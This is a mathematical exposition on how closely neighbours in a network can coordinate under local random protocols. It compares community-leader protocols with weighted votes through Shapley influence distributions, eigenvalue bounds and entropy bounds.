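A small example illustrates each step of the proof. On a long ring with r = 1, every agent flips a coin, broadcasts the result and plays the majority of the three coins it knows. Four consecutive agents have coins c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, each equal to −1 or +1. Agent 2 plays X, the majority of the first three coins, and agent 3 plays Y, the majority of the last three.

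One can write the majority of three coins as a sum of products:

X = ½c₁ + ½c₂ + ½c₃ − ½c₁c₂c₃.

If all three coins are +1, the sum is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If two are +1 and one is −1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The four terms are uncorrelated, because multiplying any two of them leaves at least one coin that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Their variances, each ¼, therefore add up to 1, the variance of X.

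Every function of independent fair coins has an expansion of this kind, with one term for each set of coins. *Sparse reconstruction in spin systems I* (Galicza and Pete, 2020) uses it to measure how much some of the coins reveal about the function's value. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes a similar expansion from statistics for other independent sources. The term for a set S of sources is the best prediction of X from the sources in S, minus the terms for all smaller sets inside S. This term depends on all the sources in S together, and terms for different sets are uncorrelated.

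The expansion makes it easy to say how much a set of sources explains. Let X_T be the piece for the set T. Someone who knows only the sources in S can work out the pieces that involve no other sources, and the best guess for each remaining piece is zero. The variance of the best prediction is therefore

v(S) = Σ E[X_T²],

where the sum runs over the non-empty sets T inside S. In the example, one coin explains ¼ of the variance of X, two coins explain ½, and all three explain everything. The third coin adds as much as the first two together, because it completes the term c₁c₂c₃ as well as bringing its own.

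### Dividing the credit among sources

Choosing leaders requires a single number for each source's influence, and these numbers should add up to 1. They are hard to assign because some pieces depend on several sources at once. Economists face the same problem with teams whose members produce more together than the sum of what they would produce alone.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team produces among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each is credited with the increase in the team's value when it joins. A member's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

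For example, a follower might copy its leader's coin with probability ¾ and play the opposite with probability ¼. Its action then depends on the coin and on its own private choice of whether to copy. The coin alone partly predicts the action, and this prediction has variance ¼. The private choice alone gives no information about the action, but together with the coin it determines the action completely.

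| Order of joining | Credit to leader's coin | Credit to follower's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin first | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Choice first | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Averaging over all orders is laborious, since ten sources have 3.6 million orders. The expansion gives a shortcut. Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies four requirements, which Owen and Prieur list. The credits must add up to the total value, members who always contribute equally must get equal credit, members who never contribute must get none, and if the value is a sum of two parts, dividing each part separately and adding the credits must give the same result as dividing the whole.

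Here the total value is a sum with one part for each piece. A piece contributes its variance once all its sources are present, and nothing before that. Its sources are therefore in exactly the same position, and they share its variance equally. Adding up the shares gives the influence of source k on X:

μ_X(k) = Σ E[X_S²] / |S|,

where the sum runs over the sets S that contain k, and |S| is the number of sources in S. For the follower, the piece that depends on the coin alone has variance ¼, and the piece that depends on both sources has ¾. The coin gets ¼ plus half of ¾, or 5/8, as before.

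For the majority of three coins, each coin gets ¼ from its own term and a third of ¼ from the joint term, which makes 1/3. This is clear from symmetry, but the formula also works for protocols without symmetry.

Hutchcroft and colleagues call μ_X the Shapley influence distribution. It is a probability distribution because the influences are never negative and add up to the variance of X, which is 1. It gives no influence to agents more than r steps away, because they contribute nothing to the prediction. Under the protocol "always play +1", the action has no variance, so there would be no influence to divide.

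Galicza and Pete, who also linked their results to the Shapley value, had already used the same distribution for fair coins. They pick a piece at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance, and then pick one of its coins at random. They used this to prove that if all n coins play the same role in a function, any m of them explain at most m/n of its variance. In the majority of three coins, one coin explains 1/4 of the variance, below the bound of 1/3, and two explain 1/2, below the bound of 2/3.

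### Neighbours who match have similar influences

If two neighbours nearly always match, the same sources must matter to both of them to a similar degree. The proof needs this in a precise form. The total variation distance between two influence distributions is

d = ½ Σ |μ_X(k) − μ_Y(k)|,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no source influences both agents. In the example, agent 2 gives influence 1/3 to each of the coins 1, 2 and 3, and agent 3 gives 1/3 to each of 2, 3 and 4. They differ only at coins 1 and 4, so d = 1/3.

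Hutchcroft and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for any two outcomes X and Y with mean 0 and variance 1,

d ≤ √E[(X − Y)²].

They regard this inequality as their main technical contribution, and its proof is short. If two agents give different variances to a piece, the sources in the piece share the difference, so the influences cannot differ by more in total than the pieces do:

d ≤ ½ Σ |E[X_S²] − E[Y_S²]|.

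A difference of two squares is a product, and each term on the right equals |E[(X_S − Y_S)(X_S + Y_S)]|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the sum of the first factors' squares, times the same for the second factors. Since the pieces are uncorrelated, these sums of squares are simply E[(X − Y)²] and E[(X + Y)²]. Hence

d ≤ ½ · √E[(X − Y)²] · √E[(X + Y)²].

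The last square root is at most 2, because X and Y each have variance 1, and this gives the result.

(X − Y)² is 4 when two agents mismatch and 0 when they match, so if they mismatch with probability p, its expected value is 4p and d is at most 2√p. If neighbours mismatch once in 10,000 times, their influence distributions are at most 0.02 apart.

In the example, the two agents mismatch if coins 2 and 3 differ and coins 1 and 4 also differ, which has probability ¼. The bound on d is then 2√¼ = 1, which every pair of distributions satisfies. Comparing the pieces gives a bound of ½, and the true distance is 1/3, so most of the loss comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

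Shapley values can be more sensitive to small changes than this. Kumabe and Yoshida showed in 2024 that in some games with n players, changing the value of every team slightly can shift the division between players by an amount that grows with log n. Proposition 1 has no such factor, so it applies equally to agents with ten sources in reach and agents with a million. It assumes that the value is explained variance and that the sources are independent.

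### Choosing leaders with shared clocks

Each agent now picks one source at random as its leader, with probabilities given by its influence distribution. Neighbours with similar distributions should usually pick the same leader. If agents drew independently, two agents influenced only by the same three sources, and equally by each, would pick different leaders two thirds of the time. Always picking the most influential source also fails, because when two sources are almost equally influential, a tiny difference between neighbours' distributions can change which one ranks first.

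The solution is to use the same random numbers for everyone. Give every source k a random time E_k from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Agent i divides each time by the influence that the source has on it, and picks the source with the smallest result:

leader of i = the k that minimises E_k / μ_i(k).

Dividing by the influence speeds up the clocks of influential sources. Agent i then picks source k with probability exactly μ_i(k), by a standard property of exponential distributions. It never picks a source that has no influence on it, so its leader is always within r steps.

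In the example, all the influences are equal, so each agent picks the source with the earliest time among the three it knows. Each of the four coins is equally likely to have the earliest time. If coin 2 or coin 3 is earliest, both agents pick it. If coin 1 is earliest, agent 2 picks it but agent 3 cannot, and the reverse holds for coin 4. The two agents therefore pick different leaders with probability ½.

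Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos found in 2002 that one can make random choices for any number of distributions at once so that any two choices differ with probability at most 2d. Angel and Spinka (2019), in *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables*, give the version with exponential clocks and the slightly better bound 2d/(1 + d). They first calculate the probability that two agents, with influences p and q, both pick source k:

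1 / Σ max(p_v/p_k, q_v/q_k),

where the sum runs over all sources v. Each term in the sum is at most max(p_v, q_v)/min(p_k, q_k). The larger of the two influences at each source add up to 1 + d, and the smaller ones to 1 − d. The probability that the agents agree on some source is therefore at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), which leaves at most 2d/(1 + d) for disagreement. In the example, with d = 1/3, this is exactly ½.

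Two agents can always make their choices so that they differ with probability d. With three agents, some pair may have to differ more often. Suppose there are three possible leaders, A, B and C. One agent divides its influence equally between A and B, another between A and C, and the third between B and C. Any two of these distributions are at distance ½. But no leader is available to all three agents, so at least two of the three pairs always disagree. A pair therefore disagrees at least 2/3 of the time on average, which is the value of 2d/(1 + d) at d = ½. Angel and Spinka show that any general bound that is better than 2d/(1 + d) at some distance must be worse at another.

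Hutchcroft and Lopez (2024), in *A relation between isoperimetry and total variation decay*, had already used choices of this kind to divide networks. They started an n-step random walk at each agent and compared the distributions of neighbours' endpoints. If these distributions are nearly the same, the network can be divided into pieces of diameter at most 2n, most of which have few boundary ties for their size. In the coordination game, influence distributions replace the endpoint distributions.

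### Cutting the ties between different leaders

The last step is to cut every tie between people with different leaders. Everyone in each connected piece that remains has the same leader, who is within r steps of them all.

By the previous two steps, the probability of cutting the tie between i and j is at most 2√E[(X_i − X_j)²]. The expected share of ties cut is at most the average of this over all ties. Jensen's inequality implies that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average of E[(X_i − X_j)²] is 2ε. The expected share is therefore at most

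2√(2ε) = √(8ε).

At least one outcome of the clocks cuts no more ties than the average, and it provides the division that the theorem promises.

The leader of a piece may not belong to it, because an agent whom a whole group follows may itself have picked someone else. Hutchcroft and colleagues define amenability with leaders who belong to their pieces, and under that definition the theorem can fail when some agents have very many neighbours. Suppose 5,000 agents form a club in which everyone knows everyone. Each club member also knows everyone in its own separate group of 100 agents. Each group has two sides of 50, and each agent in it knows everyone on the other side but nobody on its own. With r = 1, each group can copy its club member's coin while the whole club follows a single leader. Then only the ties between the club and the groups can mismatch, and the inefficiency is 0.02.

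For this value, the theorem guarantees a division that cuts at most 40% of the ties. But if the leaders are club members, every division cuts almost half. A group stays together only if its club member leads it, so the division must separate nearly all club members from one another.

One remedy is to let outsiders lead, as Peretz and Kraizberg do. The theorem and the limit δ²/8 are then correct as stated. The other is to keep members as leaders and double the radius, which is enough because any two agents within r steps of the same outsider are at most 2r steps apart. A family of networks that splits under one remedy also splits under the other, since r can be any fixed number.

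### How much the argument loses

The clocks often produce a much better division than the formula √(8ε) suggests. If the original protocol is a leader protocol, each agent's whole influence belongs to its leader, so members of a community have identical distributions. The clocks then reproduce the original communities with no extra cuts, although the formula allows for far more.

The majority rule on a long ring is a less obvious case. With message radius r, each agent has 2r + 1 equally influential sources and shares all but one with each neighbour. Neighbours pick different leaders with probability 1/(r + 1). The table compares this probability with the formula and with the best division, which uses equal blocks.

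| r | Inefficiency ε of the majority rule | √(8ε) | Share of ties the clocks cut | Share cut with equal blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.67 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The formula √(8ε) is informative only when the inefficiency ε is below 1/8. At higher values of ε the formula exceeds 1, and no division can cut more than all the ties. For the majority rule, ε is below 1/8 only when r is above 20. But even at r = 10, agents would do about twice as well by following the leaders that the clocks pick as by playing the majority.

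For other outcomes the square root is unavoidable. In the earlier ring example, agents can choose any real number and take weighted sums of nearby coins, with weights that fall steadily with distance. For r = 3, the true distance between neighbours' influence distributions is 0.36 and Proposition 1 gives 0.43, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step loses little. If ε is one minus the covariance of neighbours' numbers, √(8ε) is never more than seven times the share of ties that the best division cuts. Peretz and Kraizberg use this example to show that no bound for real-valued outcomes can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. For actions that are −1 or +1, they prove a sharper bound by measuring information instead of variance.

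### Outcomes other than actions in this game

The proof hardly depends on messages or payoffs, so Hutchcroft and colleagues state the result more generally as Theorem 3. Each agent has an independent random source, and each agent's outcome X_i is any function of the sources within r steps of that agent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the average of ½E[(X_i − X_j)²] over all ties is at most ε, the network is (√(8ε), r)-amenable.

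For outcomes with variance 1, ½E[(X_i − X_j)²] is one minus the correlation between X_i and X_j. So if every division into communities of radius r cuts at least a share δ of the ties, the average correlation between neighbours is at most 1 − δ²/8. For actions of −1 and +1, one minus the correlation is twice the probability of a mismatch, so the bound reduces to Theorem 2.

The general version covers agents who play repeatedly and observe only their neighbours' past actions. The time t replaces the message radius. In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, the average correlation between neighbours cannot exceed 0.986 at any fixed time, whatever rule the agents use to react to what they observe. This limit stops applying only after enough rounds for information to cross much of the network.

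Agents may also have private tastes, such as a preference for one of two words. If tastes are independent across agents, each agent's taste is part of its random source, but the theorem then limits correlation and not the number of mismatches. Suppose every agent independently prefers the first word with probability 0.95 and uses the word it prefers. Neighbours match about 90% of the time, although their choices are uncorrelated. Applying the theorem requires subtracting each agent's average action and rescaling the remainder to variance 1.

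The impossibility result requires independence. If friends tend to have similar tastes because they grew up in the same place, or if everyone sees the same advertisement, neighbours' outcomes can be highly correlated on any network.

Peretz and Kraizberg point out that the same proof works when access to sources does not depend on distance. For example, the sources may be radio stations or newspapers, and each agent may follow any selection of them. A community is then a group of agents who all have at least one source in common. If everybody hears the same station, the whole population is a single community, even if the network of friendships splits.

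### What earlier theorems had to assume

Mathematicians had proved similar limits on correlation, but for more regular networks. Csóka, Harangi and Virág (2018), in *Entropy and expansion*, also start from outcomes that depend on independent sources. They reveal the sources one at a time and at each step record how much uncertainty disappears about each agent's outcome and about each neighbouring pair's outcomes. Revealing a source affects only the agents it can reach. If those agents have many ties to agents it cannot reach, the pairs joined by these ties must retain substantial independent uncertainty.

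Let ψ be the smallest number of boundary ties per member among all sets of agents that a single source can reach. If everyone has d neighbours and all outcomes have the same variance, Csóka and colleagues prove that the average correlation between neighbours is at most

√(1 − (ψ/d)²).

In a large random network where everyone has three neighbours, ψ is about 1. The average correlation is then at most 0.943, so the inefficiency is at least 0.057, about four times the lower limit of 0.014 from Theorem 2. For two-valued actions, an inequality for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, raises the lower limit to about 0.12.

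The weakness of this approach is that ψ depends on the worst set in the network. Suppose a network of a million agents with three neighbours each contains one group of five connected to the rest by a single tie. For r of 2 or more, ψ falls to 1/5, and the limit on inefficiency from the correlation bound drops from 0.057 to 0.002. Under Theorem 2 the limit hardly changes, because the five agents have only a few of the 1.5 million ties.

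Backhausz and Virág (2015), in *Spectral measures of factor of i.i.d. processes on vertex-transitive graphs*, assume much more symmetry and get a more complete answer. They study infinite networks that look the same from every agent, where all agents apply the same rule to the random sources around them. They use the network's spectrum, the infinite counterpart of its eigenvalues, to describe exactly which patterns of correlation are possible. On the infinite tree where every agent has three neighbours, the average correlation between neighbours can be at most 2√2/3, the same 0.943 as before.

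Requiring every agent to follow the same rule excludes protocols in which a planner assigns leaders and members in advance. Theorem 3 allows such roles and applies to any finite network, even if some agents have far more neighbours than others.

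## A lower bound that can be computed for a given network

The lower bound δ²/8 from Theorem 2 is often far too low, and it requires knowing δ, the smallest share of ties that any division into communities cuts. The theorem relies on expanding actions into pieces, and the same expansion gives a second lower bound, which is much higher on many networks and can be computed without searching for a division.

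The calculation uses eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue λ of a connected network is the number for which one can give every agent a positive value such that its neighbours' values add up to λ times its own. On a ring, everyone can have the value 1, so λ = 2. In a group of m agents who all know one another, λ = m − 1. For a hub with D neighbours who do not know one another, λ = √D. The proof needs one standard fact. If each agent i holds any number x_i, positive or negative, then

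2 Σ x_i x_j ≤ λ Σ x_i²,

where the first sum runs over all ties and the second over all agents.

### From pieces to a floor

Let X_{i,S} be the piece of agent i's action that depends on the sources in the set S. Pieces for different sets are uncorrelated, even if they belong to different agents, so the correlation between neighbours i and j is the sum of E[X_{i,S} X_{j,S}] over all S.

Take one set S and any source k in it. An agent more than r steps from k learns nothing about k's random choices, so its piece for S is zero. All the non-zero pieces for S therefore belong to agents in B_r(k). If λ is now the largest eigenvalue of any r-neighbourhood in the network, the fact above gives

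2 Σ E[X_{i,S} X_{j,S}] ≤ λ Σ E[X_{i,S}²].

Now add up these inequalities over all sets S. The squared pieces of each agent add up to 1, so the right-hand side becomes nλ for n agents. The left-hand side becomes the sum of the correlations between neighbours, with each tie counted once from each end. If the average degree is d, there are nd such terms, so the average correlation is at most λ/d. Hence

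I ≥ 1 − λ/d.

Like Theorem 2, this lower bound holds for obedient agents with any assignment of roles. It also holds when agents choose real numbers, if inefficiency is defined as one minus the average correlation.

On a long ring with r = 3, each neighbourhood is a chain of seven agents, with λ = 2cos(π/8), or 1.85. The floor is 0.076, compared with 0.0026 from Theorem 2 and the 1/7 that leaders achieve. Agents who choose real numbers can reach 0.076 exactly by taking weighted sums of the coins within three steps, using the seven values that define λ (0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38) as weights. The weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 1/11, which is slightly worse. With only two actions, nobody can do better than 1/7, so the eigenvalue floor on this ring is about half the true minimum, and the fraction shrinks as r grows.

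### Hubs and dense groups

A single unusual neighbourhood can make the bound useless. Suppose the average degree is 10 and one agent has 100 neighbours. Then λ is at least √100 = 10, so the bound is zero or negative. A group of eleven agents who are all neighbours of one another has the same effect. Hutchcroft and colleagues note that earlier proofs based on eigenvalues work for highly symmetric networks but do not carry over to networks with rare odd regions.

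If the trouble is confined to a few ties, one can leave them out and assume that they always match. If these ties make up a share s of the total, and λ' is the largest eigenvalue of any r-neighbourhood without them, the same argument gives

I ≥ 1 − s − λ'/d.

One hub with 100 neighbours then makes almost no difference in a network with a million ties. But this remedy helps little if hubs hold a large share of the ties, as they do in many online networks.

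### Networks without short cycles

The bound works well when everyone has d neighbours and there are no short cycles. Every r-neighbourhood is then a tree whose largest eigenvalue is below 2√(d − 1), however large r is.

To see why, treat the agent in the middle as the root of the tree. For a tie between a parent p and a child c,

2x_p x_c ≤ x_p²/√(d − 1) + √(d − 1) · x_c²,

because the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is a square. Add this up over all ties. An agent other than the root has at most d − 1 children, so its x² appears with a factor of at most √(d − 1) from the ties to its children and another √(d − 1) from the tie to its parent. The root has d children and no parent, and its factor of d/√(d − 1) is no larger. The total is therefore at most 2√(d − 1) · Σ x_i². Equality is impossible in a finite tree because the agents at its edge have no children.

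The floor for every r is thus

I ≥ 1 − 2√(d − 1)/d,

which is 0.057 for d = 3, 0.134 for d = 4 and 0.4 for d = 10. Since the inefficiency is twice the share of mismatched pairs, at least 2.9%, 6.7% and 20% of neighbouring pairs mismatch. Large random networks in which everyone has d neighbours do contain a few short cycles. Leaving out one tie from each removes them, and the share of ties this takes shrinks to zero as the network grows.

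The correlation bound by Csóka and colleagues gives the same floor on these networks. For protocols in which all agents follow the same rule, Backhausz, Szegedy and Virág (2013), in *Ramanujan graphings and correlation decay in local algorithms*, had already proved that the correlation between two agents k steps apart is at most

(k + 1 − 2k/d) / (d − 1)^(k/2).

At k = 1 this equals 2√(d − 1)/d. They also showed that no smaller bound holds for all rules with real-valued outcomes. The formula does not depend on the message radius r, although the network must have no cycles shorter than k + 2r + 2. When d = 3, agents ten steps apart have a correlation of at most 0.14, so they match at most 57% of the time even if messages travel a hundred steps. On a long ring, by contrast, agents ten steps apart almost always match if r is large enough.

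If agents are assigned roles, two particular agents ten steps apart can always match, for example by copying the same leader. The bound on neighbours still holds because it applies to the average over all ties.

### Leaders and other protocols compared

Leader protocols stay well above this floor. The earlier count of border ties for three neighbours each works for any d. A community of m agents has (d − 2)m + 2 border ties, and the share of ties cut is

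1 − 2/d + 2/(dm).

This is always more than 1 − 2/d, which is 1/3 for d = 3. The table compares this limit on leaders with four limits that apply to all protocols, on networks without short cycles and at any fixed r.

| Lower limit on mismatched pairs | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All protocols, square-root bound (Hutchcroft and colleagues) | 0.7% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| All protocols, entropy bound (Peretz and Kraizberg) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
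| All protocols, eigenvalue bound | 2.9% | 6.7% | 20% |
| All protocols, entropy of neighbouring pairs (Csóka and colleagues) | 6.1% | 11.0% | 24.3% |
| Leader protocols only | 16.7% | 25% | 40% |

The highest lower bound for all protocols comes from Csóka and colleagues' inequality for two-valued actions. If two neighbours mismatch with probability p, their joint uncertainty is 1 + h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). By the inequality, this is at least 2(d − 1)/d bits on average on networks without short cycles. Hence h(p) ≥ 1 − 2/d, where p is now the share of mismatched pairs.

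On other networks, the eigenvalue bound can be the best of the four. In the earlier example of groups of ten joined like a tree, everyone has nine neighbours in the same group and one outside it. As r grows, λ approaches the positive solution of (λ + 1)² − 10(λ + 1) = 7, which is 9.66. The inefficiency is therefore at least 0.034. The entropy of neighbouring pairs gives a bound of 0.020, and the bound by Peretz and Kraizberg is 0.0086. Using leaders cannot bring the inefficiency below 0.08.

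### Splitting a network into two halves

Computer scientists have studied a nearly identical task called minimum bisection, which is to split a network into two equal groups with as few ties as possible between them. In a large network, a protocol with a fixed message radius assigns +1 to almost exactly half the agents and −1 to the rest, because agents far apart choose independently. The mismatched ties are then the ties between these two groups.

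Any lower limit on the number of ties between two equal halves is therefore also a lower limit on the number of mismatched pairs under any protocol. Lichev and Mitsche (2020), in *On the minimum bisection of random 3-regular graphs*, proved that in a large random network of n agents with three neighbours each, at least 0.1033n ties run between any two equal halves. The network has 1.5n ties, so at least 6.9% of neighbouring pairs mismatch, slightly more than the 6.1% lower bound for every network without short cycles. They also proved that some division into equal halves has at most 0.1398n ties between them, or 9.3% of all ties.

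Good halves do not have to consist of small communities, so they can avoid many of the mismatches that leader protocols cause. But agents have to find such halves using messages that travel only a limited distance.

### A weighted vote

*Factors of IID on Trees* (Lyons, 2014) describes a local rule that does this fairly well. Every agent draws a number from a normal distribution with mean zero and broadcasts it. Each agent then adds up the numbers it knows, giving less weight to those from farther away, and plays +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

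In the finite-radius version, the weight falls by a factor of √(d − 1) with each step while the number of agents at that distance grows by a factor of d − 1, so every distance contributes equally to the variance of the sum. Neighbours share most of what they hear, and as r grows the correlation between their sums approaches 2√(d − 1)/d, the highest value the eigenvalue bound allows.

The agents must choose one of two actions, however, so they can use only the sign of the sum. Two normal variables with correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For large r, the share of mismatched pairs therefore approaches

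arccos(2√(d − 1)/d) / π,

which is 10.8% for d = 3, 16.7% for d = 4 and 29.5% for d = 10. In each case this is well below the limit for leaders. Lyons shows that a further step improves the result slightly. Some agents end up with more neighbours on the other side than on their own, and in certain local patterns they can switch without disturbing one another.

Leaders may still do better at short range. The table gives inefficiencies for d = 3. The weights are the values that define λ on each r-neighbourhood, which work slightly better than weights reduced by the same factor at every step.

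| r | Eigenvalue floor | Leaders, at least | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Limit as r grows | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The vote beats every leader protocol from r = 5 on. A longer reach barely improves the leader protocols on such a network, but it keeps improving the vote.

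The vote as described relies on agents following the protocol, since an agent who announced an enormous number could make all its neighbours copy its sign. Replacing the normal draws with fair coin flips prevents this. A coin has only two values, and by symmetry an agent gains nothing by announcing one rather than the other, provided that its message is public. If r is large, a weighted sum of coin flips is almost normally distributed, so the share of mismatches hardly changes.

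Some agents may still prefer to respond differently to the coins they read. If they switch one at a time, as the expelled agents do under public messages, the result is an equilibrium at least as efficient as the vote.

### The mirror problem

Work on maximum cut, in which neighbours want to differ, provides further evidence. On a network without short cycles, agents can turn a rule for matching into a rule for differing by reversing the sign of every number that comes from an odd distance. For any number that two neighbours both use, exactly one of them is at an odd distance from its source, so only that neighbour reverses it. If the original rule treats the two actions alike, neighbours differ under the new rule with the same probability that they matched under the original.

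For d = 3, Lyons's vote makes 89.2% of neighbouring pairs differ. *Whither quantum advantage?* (2026) evaluates a classical local algorithm with a radius of up to 32. It reports that a quantum algorithm with a radius of 17 reached 89.7%, and that the best earlier guarantee for networks without short cycles was 91.2%. A local rule that reached 91.2% and treated both actions alike would leave 8.8% of pairs mismatched in the coordination game. On random networks where every node has three neighbours, any protocol leaves at least 6.9% of pairs mismatched.

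### Many neighbours

As d grows, all protocols on these networks approach the coin-flip benchmark, but at different speeds. The average correlation between neighbours is below 2/d with leaders and about 1.27/√d with the weighted vote. The eigenvalue bound allows up to 2/√d. The vote's sums reach that limit, but taking only their signs multiplies the correlation by 2/π, or about 0.64.

*Local algorithms for Maximum Cut and Minimum Bisection* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2021) reduces the loss from rounding by letting each agent approach its action gradually. Each agent keeps a running total and adds a small amount at each step, based on messages that carry randomness from one step farther away. The size of each addition depends on the messages the agent has already received. The rule moves the total towards −1 or +1 while keeping neighbours' totals as similar as possible, so little rounding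 remains at the end. This raises the factor from 0.64 to 0.763 and the correlation to about 1.53/√d.

The number 0.763 describes the lowest energy that particles can reach in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model in physics, in which every pair of particles interacts with a random strength. Amir Dembo, Andrea Montanari and Subhabrata Sen had shown that the same number determines the best division of a large random network into halves when d is large, so no protocol can do noticeably better than the gradual rule on such networks. On other networks without short cycles, a planner who assigns different roles might do better, but the entropy of neighbouring pairs limits the correlation to about 1.67/√d.

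When El Alaoui and colleagues published their theorem, it depended on the unproved assumption that a certain function in the theory of the model is strictly increasing. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, credits Chen with proving what the assumption requires. The theorem still applies only when d is large compared with the message radius. El Alaoui and colleagues leave open which local rule is best for a fixed d, such as 3 or 10.

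The gradual rule's advantage over leaders grows without limit as a ratio of correlations, since 1.53/√d is at least 0.76√d times as large as 2/d, but the difference in their mismatch rates shrinks towards zero as d grows. With 100 neighbours each, more than 49% of pairs mismatch under leaders, about 44% under the weighted vote and, if the formula for large d is accurate there, about 42% under the gradual rule. With 10,000 neighbours each, more than 49.9% mismatch under leaders and about 49.2% under the gradual rule.

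## Whether other protocols beat community leaders

The weighted vote beats every leader protocol by a modest factor on networks without short cycles, once messages travel far enough. The gap could be far wider on other networks. If the best leader protocol has an inefficiency of 0.1, Theorem 2 guarantees only that every other protocol has an inefficiency of at least 0.00125, which is 80 times smaller.

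Hutchcroft and colleagues left open whether leader protocols are always optimal. The vote shows that they are not. In June, Peretz and Kraizberg (2026), in *Improved Amenability Bounds for Local Coordination Games*, proved that leaders lose at most a logarithmic factor. In the November revision, they also proved that no constant factor is enough, which means other protocols can reduce mismatches by more than any fixed factor. They describe the claim that a constant factor is enough as a conjecture by Hutchcroft and colleagues, who only pose a question.

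Both results compare two numbers for the same network and message radius. I_leader is the lowest expected inefficiency of any leader protocol, where a leader need not belong to the community that follows it. I_bin is the lowest expected inefficiency of any protocol in which every agent plays −1 and +1 equally often.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The proof of the logarithmic bound replaces variance with entropy. If an outcome takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

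H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. The mutual information of X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose two neighbours each play −1 and +1 equally often and mismatch with probability p. Given one neighbour's action, the only uncertainty about the other's is whether it matches. That uncertainty is h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the neighbours mismatch 1% of the time, it is about 0.08 bits.

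### What each source reveals

Peretz and Kraizberg number all the agents and reveal their random choices in that order, much as Csóka and colleagues do. At each step they record how much more one knows about agent i's action X. The credit of source k is

μ_X(k) = I(X; Z₁, …, Z_k) − I(X; Z₁, …, Z_{k−1}).

Credits are never negative, because an extra source cannot reduce what one knows. They add up to 1, because the sources together determine the action, which has one bit of entropy. A source more than r steps away gets no credit. The credits therefore form an influence distribution, just as the Shapley values did.

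In the earlier example on the ring, agent 2 plays the majority of coins 1, 2 and 3, and agent 3 plays the majority of coins 2, 3 and 4. Revealing the coins in order gives these credits:

| Coin | Credit for agent 2's action | Credit for agent 3's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last coin an agent uses gets the most credit, because it decides the vote whenever the first two disagree. Shapley values remove this effect by averaging over all orders, and the June version of the proof used them. A single order works just as well, because choosing leaders does not require fair credits. It only requires that agents who act alike have similar credits, so they must all use the same order.

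If two agents mismatch with probability p, the total variation distance between their credits is at most h(p). The information the sources give about the pair of actions (X, Y) is the information they give about X, plus the information they give about Y to someone who already knows X. The second part starts at zero, never falls as sources are added, and ends at h(p). The credits for the pair therefore exceed the credits for X by non-negative amounts that add up to h(p). The same argument holds with X and Y swapped, so the credits for X and Y differ by at most 2h(p) in total. The total variation distance is half this total difference, so it is at most h(p).

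The two agents in the example mismatch with probability ¼. The bound is h(¼) = 0.81, and the true distance is 0.5.

### From credits to leaders

The rest of the proof follows Hutchcroft and colleagues. Agents pick leaders with the shared clocks of Angel and Spinka, so two neighbours pick different leaders with probability at most 2h(p). The function h is concave, which means that the average of h(p) over all ties is at most h of the average p. The average p is half the inefficiency, so

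I_leader ≤ 2h(I_bin / 2).

When the inefficiency ε of the other protocol is small, the right-hand side is about ε(log₂(2/ε) + 1.44). The factor in brackets limits how much worse leaders can do than the other protocol, and it grows slowly as ε falls.

| Best leader protocol | All protocols, at least (Theorem 2) | All protocols, at least (entropy bound) | Largest possible ratio (entropy bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
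| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000125 | 0.00078 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000125 | 0.000061 | 16 |

Under Theorem 2, the ratio in the last row could be as high as 8,000.

The limit h(p) on the distance between credits cannot be lowered in general. Suppose a leader plays the result of its own coin flip, and a follower copies the leader's action with probability 1 − p and plays the opposite with probability p. If the leader's coin comes first in the order, it gets credit 1 − h(p) for the follower's action, and the follower's private choice gets h(p). The coin gets all the credit for the leader's action, so the distance is exactly h(p). When p = 1%, h(p) is about eight times the probability of a mismatch.

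Reversing the order removes the problem in this case. The follower's private choice on its own reveals nothing about the action, so the coin gets full credit from both agents and the distance is zero. The bound on I_leader holds for every order, so one can choose the order that gives the best division. The example therefore doesn't show whether the bound on I_leader is the best possible.

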